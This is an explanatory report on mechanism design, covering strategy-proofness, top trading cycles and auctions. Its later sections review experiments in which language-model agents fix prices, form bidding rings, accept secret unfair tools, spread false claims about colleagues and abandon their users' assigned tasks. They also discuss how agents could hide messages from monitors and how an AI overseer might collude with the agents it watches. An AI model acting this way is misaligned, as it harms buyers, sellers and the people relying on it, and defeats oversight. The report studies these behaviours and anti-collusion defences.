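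Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2016), in *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies*, find the same link between individual and group strategy-proofness in matching, cost sharing, house allocation and auctions, and trace it to a structure these problems share.

### Top trading cycles

Top trading cycles, which Shapley and Herbert Scarf credited to Gale, treats priorities as property that agents can trade. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) describes the version in which each agent owns a house. Each agent points to the owner of its favourite house. At least one cycle must form, because there are finitely many agents and each points to someone. Every agent in a cycle gets its favourite house and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the houses that remain.

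When each place has a priority list, the highest-ranked remaining agent on that list acts as the place's owner. In the example, i owns a and k owns b. Agent i wants b and points to k, while k and j want a and point to i. Agents i and k form a cycle and swap, which leaves j with nothing.

| | Agent i | Agent j | Agent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | second choice | nothing | second choice |
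| Deferred acceptance, j withdraws | first choice | nothing | first choice |
| Top trading cycles, with or without j | first choice | nothing | first choice |

Agents i and k swap in the first round whatever j reports, so j cannot help or hurt them, and they have no reason to pay j to withdraw.

### Non-bossiness

Economists call a rule non-bossy if no agent can change another agent's assignment without changing its own. Deferred acceptance is bossy because of agents like j. Szilvia Pápai proved in 2000 that if agents with strict preferences each receive one indivisible object, a rule is strongly group strategy-proof exactly when it is strategy-proof and non-bossy (cited in Feng and Coreno, 2026, *Breaking Ties among Equals*).

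One direction is easy. If an agent can change someone else's assignment while keeping its own, the other person must prefer one of the two results, and the pair can manipulate the rule to get it. The other direction takes four steps:

1. Suppose honest reports give the allocation x, and a coalition's lies give a different allocation y, in which no member is worse off.
2. Start from the honest reports. One member moves the object it would get in y to the top of its list and leaves the rest in order. By strategy-proofness, it still gets the same object as in x. By non-bossiness, so does everyone else. After every member has done this in turn, the allocation is still x.
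3. Now start from the lies, and let each member in turn switch to the same new list. Each already has the object at the top of that list, so strategy-proofness lets it keep that object, and non-bossiness keeps everyone else's assignment fixed. The allocation is still y.
4. Both routes end with the same reports, so x and y must be the same allocation, which contradicts step 1.

This makes a rule much easier to check. A designer can test one agent at a time, rather than every coalition, to see whether it can gain by lying and whether it can affect others without losing anything itself.

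### Owners who sacrifice one agent for another

Top trading cycles protects only against groups in which no member ends up worse off. In the example with two places, j could pay i to withdraw. Agent j would then be first in line for a and would get it, and k would be worse off, with b instead. If j values a more than i values b, i and j can agree on a price.

A common owner needs no price. Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, use an example with three agents who each own the house with their number:

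| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | house 3 | house 2 | house 1 |
| Agent 2 | house 3 | house 1 | house 2 |
| Agent 3 | house 2 | house 1 | house 3 |

Under top trading cycles, agents 2 and 3 swap houses, and agent 1 keeps its own, which it likes least. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the same owner. If the owner instructs each to name the other's house as its favourite, they swap and both get their second choice, which is better for agent 1 but worse for agent 2. An owner who cares enough about agent 1 will do this, and strong group strategy-proofness doesn't rule it out.

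Hospitals in kidney exchanges face a similar choice. Each brings several patients with willing but incompatible donors, and Demoor and colleagues note that hospitals began to hold back the pairs that were easy to match. They propose running the trading procedure inside each group first and then across groups, which guarantees every patient at least what the group could have arranged alone. In the example, agents 1 and 2 swap first, and agent 1 then trades house 2 for house 3, while agent 2 ends up with house 1. If agent 2 had claimed to prefer its own house to house 1, it could have avoided the first swap and traded with agent 3 for house 3. With the guarantee to groups, the rule is therefore no longer strategy-proof.

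### Manipulations that a coalition can recognise

A coalition can often gain only if it knows how everyone else will vote. Recent work asks which lies a coalition can recognise as profitable without this knowledge. Arribillaga and colleagues and Doi and colleagues independently arrived at the same definition. A joint lie is an "obvious group manipulation" if it meets either of two conditions:

- honesty could lead to some result that every member likes less than anything the lie could lead to
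- the lie could lead to some result that every member likes better than anything honesty could lead to.

Two voters can collude under the median rule when their preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose three voters choose between no bridge, half a bridge and a whole bridge, and the median report wins. Voter 1 wants no bridge, voter 2 wants a whole one, and both consider half a bridge the worst result. If they report honestly, voter 3 decides the outcome and could choose half a bridge. If both report "no bridge", that option wins whatever voter 3 reports. They can see that this avoids their worst result without knowing anything about voter 3.

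Arribillaga and colleagues show that, for the median of an odd number n of reports, the smallest coalition with an obvious manipulation has (n + 1)/2 members. The same is true of plurality voting and nearly every rule that elects any candidate a majority ranks first. In the earlier election with 10,000 random voters, a coalition that knew the lead might need only 40 members, while one that didn't would need half the electorate. A designer can therefore make small coalitions much weaker by keeping votes and polls secret, although agents that can predict how copies of themselves will vote may not need a poll.

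Most voting rules do not give full protection, even under this weaker standard. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, with at least three alternatives and unrestricted preferences, a rule based only on voters' favourites has obvious group manipulations unless it is a dictatorship. A rule that lets one voter decide unless all the others agree on something else resists every coalition of up to n − 2 members, but few electorates would accept it. Among rules that use full rankings, one exception is the Borda rule, which has no obvious group manipulations when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives.

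For housing markets, Doi and colleagues prove that top trading cycles is the only rule that has no obvious group manipulations, never gives anyone a house worse than the one they started with, and never leaves two agents who would both gain by swapping. A designer who wants the last two properties therefore gains no extra choice of rules by adopting the weaker standard, which ignores manipulations that are hard to spot. The corresponding standard for single agents doesn't narrow the choice, because every rule with those two properties meets it.

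### What the rules give up

Top trading cycles does not guarantee stability. Agent j has a higher priority at place a than agent k, yet k gets the place and j gets nothing. A school that promised priority to children who live nearby would find it hard to justify this result to j's parents.

No rule that is strategy-proof for the agents can both respect priorities and remove j's power over the others. With all three agents present, the only stable result is the one that deferred acceptance finds. If j withdraws, there are two stable results: i and k both get their first choice, or both get their second. If a stable rule picked the second, i could get its first choice by claiming that only b is acceptable, because the only stable result would then give i and k their first choices. So any stable rule that is strategy-proof for the agents must give i and k their first choices when j withdraws,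 and j can then help them without losing anything itself.

Equal treatment is also impossible without a lottery, because two agents who submit the same list can't both have the object at the top of it. Under top trading cycles, if i and k both want a, then i gets it, but if both want b, then k gets it. Feng and Coreno show that the only strongly group strategy-proof rules that avoid such reversals, and never leave unused an object that someone would prefer to their own, are those that call agents one at a time to take their favourite remaining object. Which agent goes next may depend only on what earlier agents took. Such a rule is simple, but the first agent has a large advantage, so the designer would need a good reason for the order or would have to draw it by lot.

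The median doesn't depend on how much people care or how much they know. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who give feedback on a language model's answers over many rounds. Even if all of them are honest, the median can't give full weight to the most accurate worker, so its average error per round never disappears. A rule that learned which workers to give more weight could do better, but the workers would then have a reason to compete for that weight.

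## Language-model agents in experimental markets and shared tasks

The earlier cases assume that participants can find and submit their best joint report. Language-model agents may fail to find that report, or may reach a similar one without agreeing to. Researchers have tested single agents in several strategy-proof mechanisms, mainly second-price auctions. They have tested groups of agents in other markets, where even a lone seller can gain by asking for more than its cost. No published experiment appears to have tested a coalition of language-model agents in a strategy-proof mechanism, so predictions about such a coalition have to rely on evidence from markets with different incentives.

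### Bidding alone

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran second-price auctions between three copies of the same model. Each bidder received a random value between 0 and 49, was told to maximise its expected profit, and bid only once. The table gives the average gap between bid and value, as a percentage of the average value. The figure for people was reconstructed from published experiments.

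| Bidders | Average error | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | too high |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | almost no errors |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | too low |

GPT-5-mini is the only one of these models that reasons at length before each bid. In ascending auctions, it output the best strategy at the start without going through the rounds. The models with large errors are now old, and current models probably bid close to their values when they act alone.

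Some of the errors come from the way an auction presents the choice. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that GPT-4o bid 3.3 below its value on average in a sealed second-price auction, and Google's Gemma 3 bid 5.3 below. In an ascending auction, where a bidder only decides whether to stay or leave at each price, the gaps shrank to 0.5 and 0.3. Spelling out what happens in each case roughly halved the errors. Prompting the models to think about their opponents' beliefs or to plan ahead made play worse overall.

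Errors like these can look like collusion. With three values drawn between 0 and 49, the second-highest averages 24.5. If the bidder with that value bids 3.3 too low, the seller loses about 13% of its revenue without any collusion. A seller who uses low prices to detect bidding rings therefore needs to know how the same models bid when they have no partners.

Only some bidding errors affect the price. In Albayaydh and Zhao's VCG auction, the less accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, bid between 75 and 100 for an item worth 90 to it, but it still won every time, so its errors did not change the price. An equally large error by the runner-up would have.

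The information a seller gives bidders also affects how they bid. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) ran second-price auctions with ten GPT-4o bidders, some of which were told only whether their value was high or low compared with the others. This disrupted truthful bidding, though also telling them the average value of their group reduced the problem. When the agents explained their bids, they didn't mention their rivals' values or strategies. Ignoring rivals is the right approach for a bidder acting alone in this auction, but an agent that ignores them is also unlikely to look for a partner to collude with.

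Agents are also fairly honest when they rank schools or jobs. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that agents report their true preferences under deferred acceptance much more often than people do. But top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, didn't always produce more honest rankings than an adjusted version of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof. How a mechanism is explained may matter as much as its incentives. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of deferred acceptance, a short note explaining that a rejection merely sends the application to the next choice cut the average error in rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%.

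### Programs that learn to bid

Bidders that meet repeatedly can adjust to one another. Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied this in 2022 with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each bid earns and mostly repeats the best one. When two such programs met repeatedly, their bids settled well below their common value in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models keep prices high when they act as sellers, and found a similar result when the models bid in repeated first-price auctions.

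Second-price auctions don't always escape the problem. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies programs that adjust their bids until no single fixed bid would have earned more on average. Suppose two such programs have values of 0.4 and 0.5:

1. The program with the higher value learns to bid above 0.4, so the other loses whenever it bids its value or less.
2. All those losing bids earn zero, so the losing program has no reason to prefer a bid of 0.4 to one of 0.2.
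3. Its bids therefore stay spread out below 0.4, and the winner pays less than 0.4 on average.

The seller loses money as it would to a bidding ring, but the programs have exchanged no messages and neither is trying to help the other. The programs' owners also have a reason to lie to them. The owner with a value of 0.4 can tell its program that the item is worth 0.6. The program then wins and pays less than 0.5 on average, and possibly less than 0.4. Honesty is still the best choice for anyone who bids directly, but it may not be for an owner who instructs a learning program.

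These results differ from Banchio and Skrzypacz's, perhaps because the programs learn differently and the two bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study had the same value. So a second-price rule alone doesn't guarantee competitive prices among learning bidders.

### Sellers who can send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put ten agents into a simulated metals market. Five sellers valued each lot at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price halfway between the two. It was not strategy-proof, because a seller who asked for $2 more and still found a buyer received $1 more.

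In the standard set-up, all agents used GPT-4.1 and sellers could message one another once a round. In some sessions, the sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their profit margins were too low. In others, they received a warning that a regulator was reading their messages and would revoke their licences for collusion. The last column below is a rough estimate, equal to the sellers' profit divided by the gap between the average price and $80.

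| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asks grew more alike over time, but they sold less and earned less in total. If all five had sold one lot in every round at $90, they would have made $1,500 together, more than twice what any group earned. The agents readily agreed to hold out for a high price but struggled to find one that buyers would pay.

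The effect of messages on the price is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals with and without them overlap. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five lots on offer and five buyers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear the market. A price above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion. The agents' written reasoning is stronger evidence, because a second language model found much more coordination in it when sellers could talk.

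Pressure for profit had the clearest effect, raising the average price by almost $6. Threatening the agents with the loss of their licences did not bring it back down, which suggests that an owner's instructions may matter more to agents than warnings from the market.

Mixing models made less difference. Groups of GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average, groups of Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, and mixed groups at $89.37. The mixed groups earned the highest average profit, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

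*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar game with three buyers and three sellers, in which agents could message anyone. A language model read the records and scored each game for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for one version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. These scores measure what the agents wrote to each other, and the post gives no matching figures for how the messages affected prices.

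When the organisers stopped sellers from messaging each other, some sellers colluded with buyers instead. In one game, a seller running on Claude Opus 4 asked for 40 while the buyer it was colluding with bid 64, and they traded at the midpoint of 52. The low ask and high bid put the pair ahead of their rivals, and the midpoint still gave them the price they wanted. Both gained from the trade itself, so neither had to make a side payment to the other.

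More recent models collude readily in simulations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses, compared with 4 of 12 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it interacted more with other agents in general.

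### Sellers who cannot talk

The agents in Anthropic's experiment kept colluding after they lost the private channel, because they could still see one another's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

Economists explain such behaviour by the threat of future punishment. Suppose two sellers meet again and again. Each earns π_c per round if both charge a high price and π\* if both compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns π_d for one round, and both then compete for good. If a seller values next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

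π_c/(1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δπ\*/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π\*).

With profits of 10 for a high price, 14 for undercutting and 5 for competing, δ must be at least 4/9 for collusion to last. More sellers make collusion harder. If n sellers offer identical goods and an undercutter takes the whole market once, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this reasoning with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices repeatedly and saw their own sales and profits, but were not told how demand worked. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, and a "short-sighted" agent over a short one.

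| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
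| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Three agents took longer than two to settle on a price, but the price they reached was higher relative to the competitive price. This comparison is imperfect because adding a seller usually lowers the competitive price. With five agents, no lasting collusion emerged during the experiment. Differences in patience or information weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, since a short-sighted seller can't credibly threaten punishment and a poorly informed one may not notice a rival's price cut. Differences in model size didn't help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

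*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (2025) finds the same effect of group size in repeated Dutch auctions, in which a platform posts a payout and bidders choose when to accept it. If the payout rises while nobody accepts, bidders gain by all waiting. Several language models did this without exchanging messages when there were few bidders, but prices returned to competitive levels as more joined. Some agents accepted at the same obvious moment, while others held out.

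Silent collusion does not appear in every experiment. The consultancy Keystone ran longer games between two sellers with GPT-4o and o3-mini, and prices settled at the competitive level. Keystone attributes the difference between its result and that of Fish and colleagues to its newer models and longer runs.

Having more agents does not always prevent collusion. In Anthropic's game, up to eight agents colluded when they could talk or see a shared price board. The figures also apply only when each agent works for itself, because five sellers with one owner are a monopoly.

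### Repeated second-price auctions

The classical definitions of resistance to coalitions cover collusion among learning agents in a single use of a mechanism, but not in repeated use. A 2026 review, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, instead argues that the definitions don't capture this collusion because it arises without communication. But in a single use, if no joint lie can benefit every member of a coalition, it makes no difference whether the members planned the lie or reached it without communicating.

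Suppose the three bidders from the earlier example, with values of 100, 80 and 50, meet every week in a second-price auction for a similar painting. If they all bid honestly, the bidder at 100 gains 20 a week and the bidder at 80 gains nothing. If these two take turns staying out, the bidder at 100 gains 50 every other week and the bidder at 80 gains 30 in the weeks between. They then average 25 and 15 a week, so both are better off without any side payment, even though each auction on its own is weakly group strategy-proof. As before, the bidder at 80 can bid 150 in its own weeks to keep its partner out.

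Language-model agents already propose such schemes. In the LessWrong game, Grok 4 agents suggested taking turns to make the best sale. Keeping to the plan might be easier in a second-price auction than in the pricing experiments, where a seller that undercuts its partners profits immediately. Agents that can keep prices high among competing shops could therefore probably run a second-price ring, but only a direct test can confirm this. Researchers could repeat the existing second-price experiments with a message channel, first with agents that each keep their own profit and then with agents that share it.

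### Coalitions inside a shared task

Agents can also collude when they are supposed to be working together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents a joint task, such as transferring patients between hospitals, assigning software jobs or scheduling meetings. The agents first discussed a plan and then chose their actions separately. The quality of the joint result was known for every combination of actions, so the researchers could measure how much a coalition worsened it. The tasks did not use a strategy-proof mechanism, or any mechanism designed to elicit honest reports.

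In the main experiment, two agents shared a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues measured success by "regret", the extra reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own action. A coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus its members' average regret. If members could each have earned 1 more and outsiders 3 more, the advantage is 2. A language model also scored the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The table compares each model's results with its own results when all agents used a public channel.

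| | No instruction to collude | Instruction to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models collude without instructions when they have a private channel. Their figures support this only weakly. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of 19 would show a rise about one time in three. The private channel also gives two agents more chance to coordinate legitimately. In one example without instructions, an agent told its partner which job it was taking so they wouldn't both do it. The result for agents with instructions is much stronger, since 15 or more rises would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

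Even then, agents' actions often didn't match their messages. Across the 19 models, those that wrote the most collusive messages didn't gain the largest advantages, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.14). Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude and then choose actions that don't carry out the plan. An observer who read only the messages would overestimate such a coalition and might miss a real one between agents that wrote less.

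One reason for these failures is that colluders interfered with each other. In some teams, when coalition members claimed authority over other agents or offered to trade favours, they all went for the same job, which left them with more than two and a half times as much regret as without these tactics. Presenting a bad choice to outsiders as helpful advice worked more reliably.

A coalition's power also depended on which agents it contained. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies had regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale. When coalitions of ordinary departments tried to profit without harming the overall result, their regret was 0.20 to 0.32. A coalition's size mattered more for spreading lies. As more agents repeated the same false claim that a colleague was unavailable, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to their number, although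 the final schedule often suffered less.

An agent's decision to collude can depend on how the opportunity is described. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents running on twelve models secret tools that gave them an unfair advantage. Some agents acknowledged that the tools were unfair and accepted them anyway. An agent that refuses a tool labelled as unfair may still accept it without the label.

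Agents can also keep agreements that require them to give up their own goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Copies of older models mostly fought until one locked the others out, or never settled the conflict. Copies of the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. In several of these, they held a contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them, although nothing forced them to. A cartel of such agents might therefore hold together when self-interested bidders would defect, at least if its members see the agreement as fair.

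### Copies that act alike without agreeing

Copies of one model can coordinate without an agreement because they often respond to the same situation in the same way. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their first piece of work the same name. When agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, they all constantly sent requests to try to get ahead, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million jobs. Anthropic expects deployed agents to differ more because they will have different histories and will not all be the same model.

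Reasoning about incentives often holds everyone else's reports fixed, as strategy-proofness does. This is correct for an owner who changes only its own agent's instructions, but it can mislead someone predicting what happens when a model's behaviour changes, because all copies of the model then change their reports together.

Take the two sellers from the pricing example, who earn 10 each at a high price and 5 each at a low one. If only one undercuts, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Whatever the rival does, a low price pays more. Now suppose the sellers are copies that make the same choice with probability q. Their average profits are then

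- 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q for a seller that charges the high price
- 5q + 14(1 − q) = 14 − 9q for a seller that charges the low price.

Sellers that charge the high price earn more on average if q is above 12/17, or about 71%. In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued that identical reasoners should therefore cooperate, which he called "superrationality". Critics reply that one seller's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each would still earn more by undercutting. Whichever side is right, retraining a model on whatever earned the most money would favor the high price above that threshold, because training responds to average profits.

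*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this process for two sellers who take pricing advice from the same model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and retraining changes that tendency over time. The long-run outcome depends on how closely the model's recommendations follow the tendency. Below a critical level, random variation makes the two sellers' prices differ often enough that they always become competitive in the long run. Above it, prices can settle at either a competitive or a collusive level, depending on the model's initial tendency. If the recommendations follow the tendency perfectly, the sellers end up colluding fully unless the model starts out recommending only low prices. Companies often reduce randomness to make a model more reliable, and this can make its recommendations follow the tendency closely enough to exceed the critical level.

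Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, makes the outcome more predictable because it averages out chance results that might otherwise return a colluding pair to competition. The range of starting points from which the outcome is uncertain shrinks in proportion to 1/√b, where b is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the range.

Evidence from real markets is limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits the idea that similar algorithms coordinate more easily, but it doesn't show that the competitors used the same algorithm. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, pairing a language model with a Q-learning program nearly eliminated collusion, while pairing two sizes of language model hardly reduced it. Buying agents from different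 suppliers may offer little protection if the agents still behave alike.

Similar agents don't always cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Matching choices amplify whatever the model tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, and that a group of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe.

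In a strategy-proof auction, copies of a model that share a habit of underbidding can have the same effect as a bidding ring. Suppose the bidders who value the item at 100 and 80 use the same model, which bids 60% of its value, while a third bidder bids its true value of 50. The bids are 60, 48 and 50, so the first bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, 50, instead of 80. A ring of the two would have paid the same price. The underbidding by copies of GPT-4o in Shah and colleagues' auctions was a milder version of this, though presumably a mistake.

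Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every buyer's agent bids 10% too low in the earlier market with 900 units and 1,000 buyers. The same buyers win, but the price falls from 100 to 90, and it would fall just as far with a million buyers. About ten losing buyers, whose values lie between 91 and 100, could gain by correcting their agents, while the 900 winners would have no immediate reason to. If those ten corrected their agents, the price would rise to 95, and the five winners who lost their units would then want to bid honestly too. Competition could therefore undo the shared mistake, but only if owners check how their agents bid and can change it.

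## Anti-cartel tools proposed for AI agents

Whoever runs a market for AI agents could borrow methods that governments have long used against cartels. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort these methods into five families: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They describe their proposal, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, as mainly conceptual. They did not test the tools, so the evidence comes from a few experiments by others.

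### Sanctions

A sanction deters collusion if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. The World Bank bars colluding contractors from its projects, and an Australian court banned two chief executives from managing companies for five years.

Idowu and colleagues propose similar penalties for agents. A designer can reduce the reward that a learning agent trains on, take away tools such as messaging or shared memory, or exclude the agent from valuable trades temporarily or permanently. They cite simulations by Chica and others in which pricing programs colluded progressively less as the designer raised the penalty for charging more than the market average. That penalty would also hit an honest seller whose prices are high because its costs are high.

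Penalties should fall on owners rather than agents, because an owner can drop a fined agent and register a slightly altered copy. The owner loses almost nothing by doing this unless the market operator requires a deposit that it can seize.

### Leniency and whistleblowing

Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN reported its own cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while members that cooperated later got smaller reductions. In a market of AI agents, the first member of a colluding group to hand over its records could get immunity and perhaps a reward.

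The two bidders in the second-price auction gain 30 a week by colluding. Suppose they split this equally and expect ten more auctions, after which there is a one in five chance that the seller discovers the ring and fines each of them 200. Each member then expects 10 × 15 − 0.2 × 200 = 110 from the ring. Before the first auction, the seller makes a single offer of immunity and a reward R to whichever member reports first. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, and the other pays the fine.

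| One member's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 110 | −200 |
| Report, with immunity only | 0 | −100 |
| Report, with immunity and a reward of 120 | 120 | −40 |

Immunity alone breaks the ring only if the members distrust each other. A member should report if it thinks the chance that its partner will report is above 110/210, or about 52%. With a reward above 110, reporting is better whatever the partner does. In general, with T auctions left, a share of g in each, a fine F and a chance p of discovery, the reward has to satisfy

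R > Tg − pF.

This fails when one owner runs both bidders. Silence is now worth 220 to the owner. If one agent reports, the owner collects the reward for that agent and pays 200 for the other, so a reward of 120 would leave the owner with a loss of 80. Reporting would be more profitable than silence only if the reward exceeded 420, but any reward above 200 would make it profitable to register two agents, stage a ring and have one report the other. Leaving the offer open makes the problem worse, because a common owner could collude until the last auction and then collect the reward, while separate owners would have to worry every week that a partner might report first.

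Copies of one model can weaken a reward for reporting even when they have different owners. Suppose two copies make the same choice with probability q, and the reward for reporting is 120. On average, a silent copy gets 110q − 200(1 − q) and a copy that reports gets 120(1 − q) − 40q. Silence earns more if q is above about 68%, so retraining on average profits could teach the copies not to report.

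Idowu and colleagues also describe a rule by Banerjee (2023) for sellers who keep prices high by threatening a price war. The market operator guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others then cut theirs in retaliation. In the earlier pricing example, a seller that undercut its partner earned 14 once and 5 a round afterwards, while colluding earned it 10 a round. If the operator topped up the 5 to 10, undercutting would always earn more in total than colluding. In theory the operator never has to pay anything, because prices become competitive at once. The rule would do little against a second-price ring, where a member who agreed not to bid gains nothing by bidding.

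Any reward for reporting collusion has other problems. Agents may accuse honest rivals, and the operator may struggle to check reports made up of probabilities or a model's internal data. Ring members may punish whoever reports, or agree to code that takes a deposit from anyone who reports. Agents that drifted into high prices during training may have made no agreement that they could report.

### Monitoring, market design and governance

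To detect collusion, electricity regulators look for prices that vary too little and for several firms withdrawing power stations at the same time. Procurement authorities use programs trained on the bids of past cartels. AI agents should be easier to monitor in some ways, because a market operator can log every message, bid and memory entry. The operator can also audit at random and replay an auction without the message channel to see whether the agents still coordinate. But agents can hide messages in ordinary text, and similar bids may only reflect similar training, as with the GPT-4o bidders that all bid too low.

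Market design is meant to prevent collusion rather than detect it. Idowu and colleagues note that antitrust specialists often recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then undercut its partners before they notice. This is good advice for first-price auctions, but secrecy alone won't break up a bidding ring in a second-price auction.

Other measures limit what competitors know about each other or bring in new competitors. Container shipping lines promised the European Commission they would stop announcing price rises they might not carry out. A market for agents could similarly delay its results or publish only averages. In France, three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to compete. New agents would have this effect only if they came from new owners. Regularly renaming agents would make it harder for colluders to find each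 other, but it would also help an owner bid under false names unless the market operator kept a private record of each agent's identity.

Governance covers the procedures around a market. Firms bidding for public contracts may have to sign a statement that they haven't consulted their competitors, and signing a false one is itself an offence. For agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest documenting each agent's model and instructions, keeping the people who set detection thresholds separate from those who profit from the agents, starting with small trials, and letting humans halt the market. But people can't review millions of transactions a day, and an AI system that does it for them might collude with the agents it oversees.

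### Four difficulties

Idowu and colleagues see four main difficulties, one of which is attribution. Investigators can trace a human cartel to the people who made the decisions, but high prices among agents may come from an owner's instructions, a model's training or the design of the market. Making owners responsible for their agents settles who is liable, but it may punish someone who bought a model without knowing that it tended to collude.

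AI agents are easy to copy and alter, and there is no accepted standard for how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. This makes an agent's identity hard to establish, which weakens every tool that relies on its record, including reputation scores, repeat-offender fines and permanent bans.

It can also be hard to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares ways to help language-model agents cooperate in games where each is tempted to cheat. On a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates), agents scored 0.07 with no help, 0.59 when they met repeatedly and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another. A bidding ring needs the same kind of contract for its side payments. Tewolde therefore wants evaluations to identify who benefits from cooperation and who loses. In an auction, that means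 checking what the seller and the bidders outside the ring lose.

The last difficulty is that agents may learn which patterns bring penalties and then add noise to their bids or take turns in a less regular order. The road builders in Ticino did something similar without computers. Random audits and changing thresholds make evasion harder, but frequent rule changes are also harder for honest owners to follow.

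### Written bans and enforced fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey a ban on collusion or need penalties. Two language-model agents acted as firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm could make two products and could not send messages. They could collude by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival.

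Some pairs of firms had no rule against colluding, and others had a written ban in their instructions. A third group faced a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the conditions for moving between them. An ordinary program, not a language model, checked the firms' output and applied the penalties. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, and firms that stopped colluding could regain good standing.

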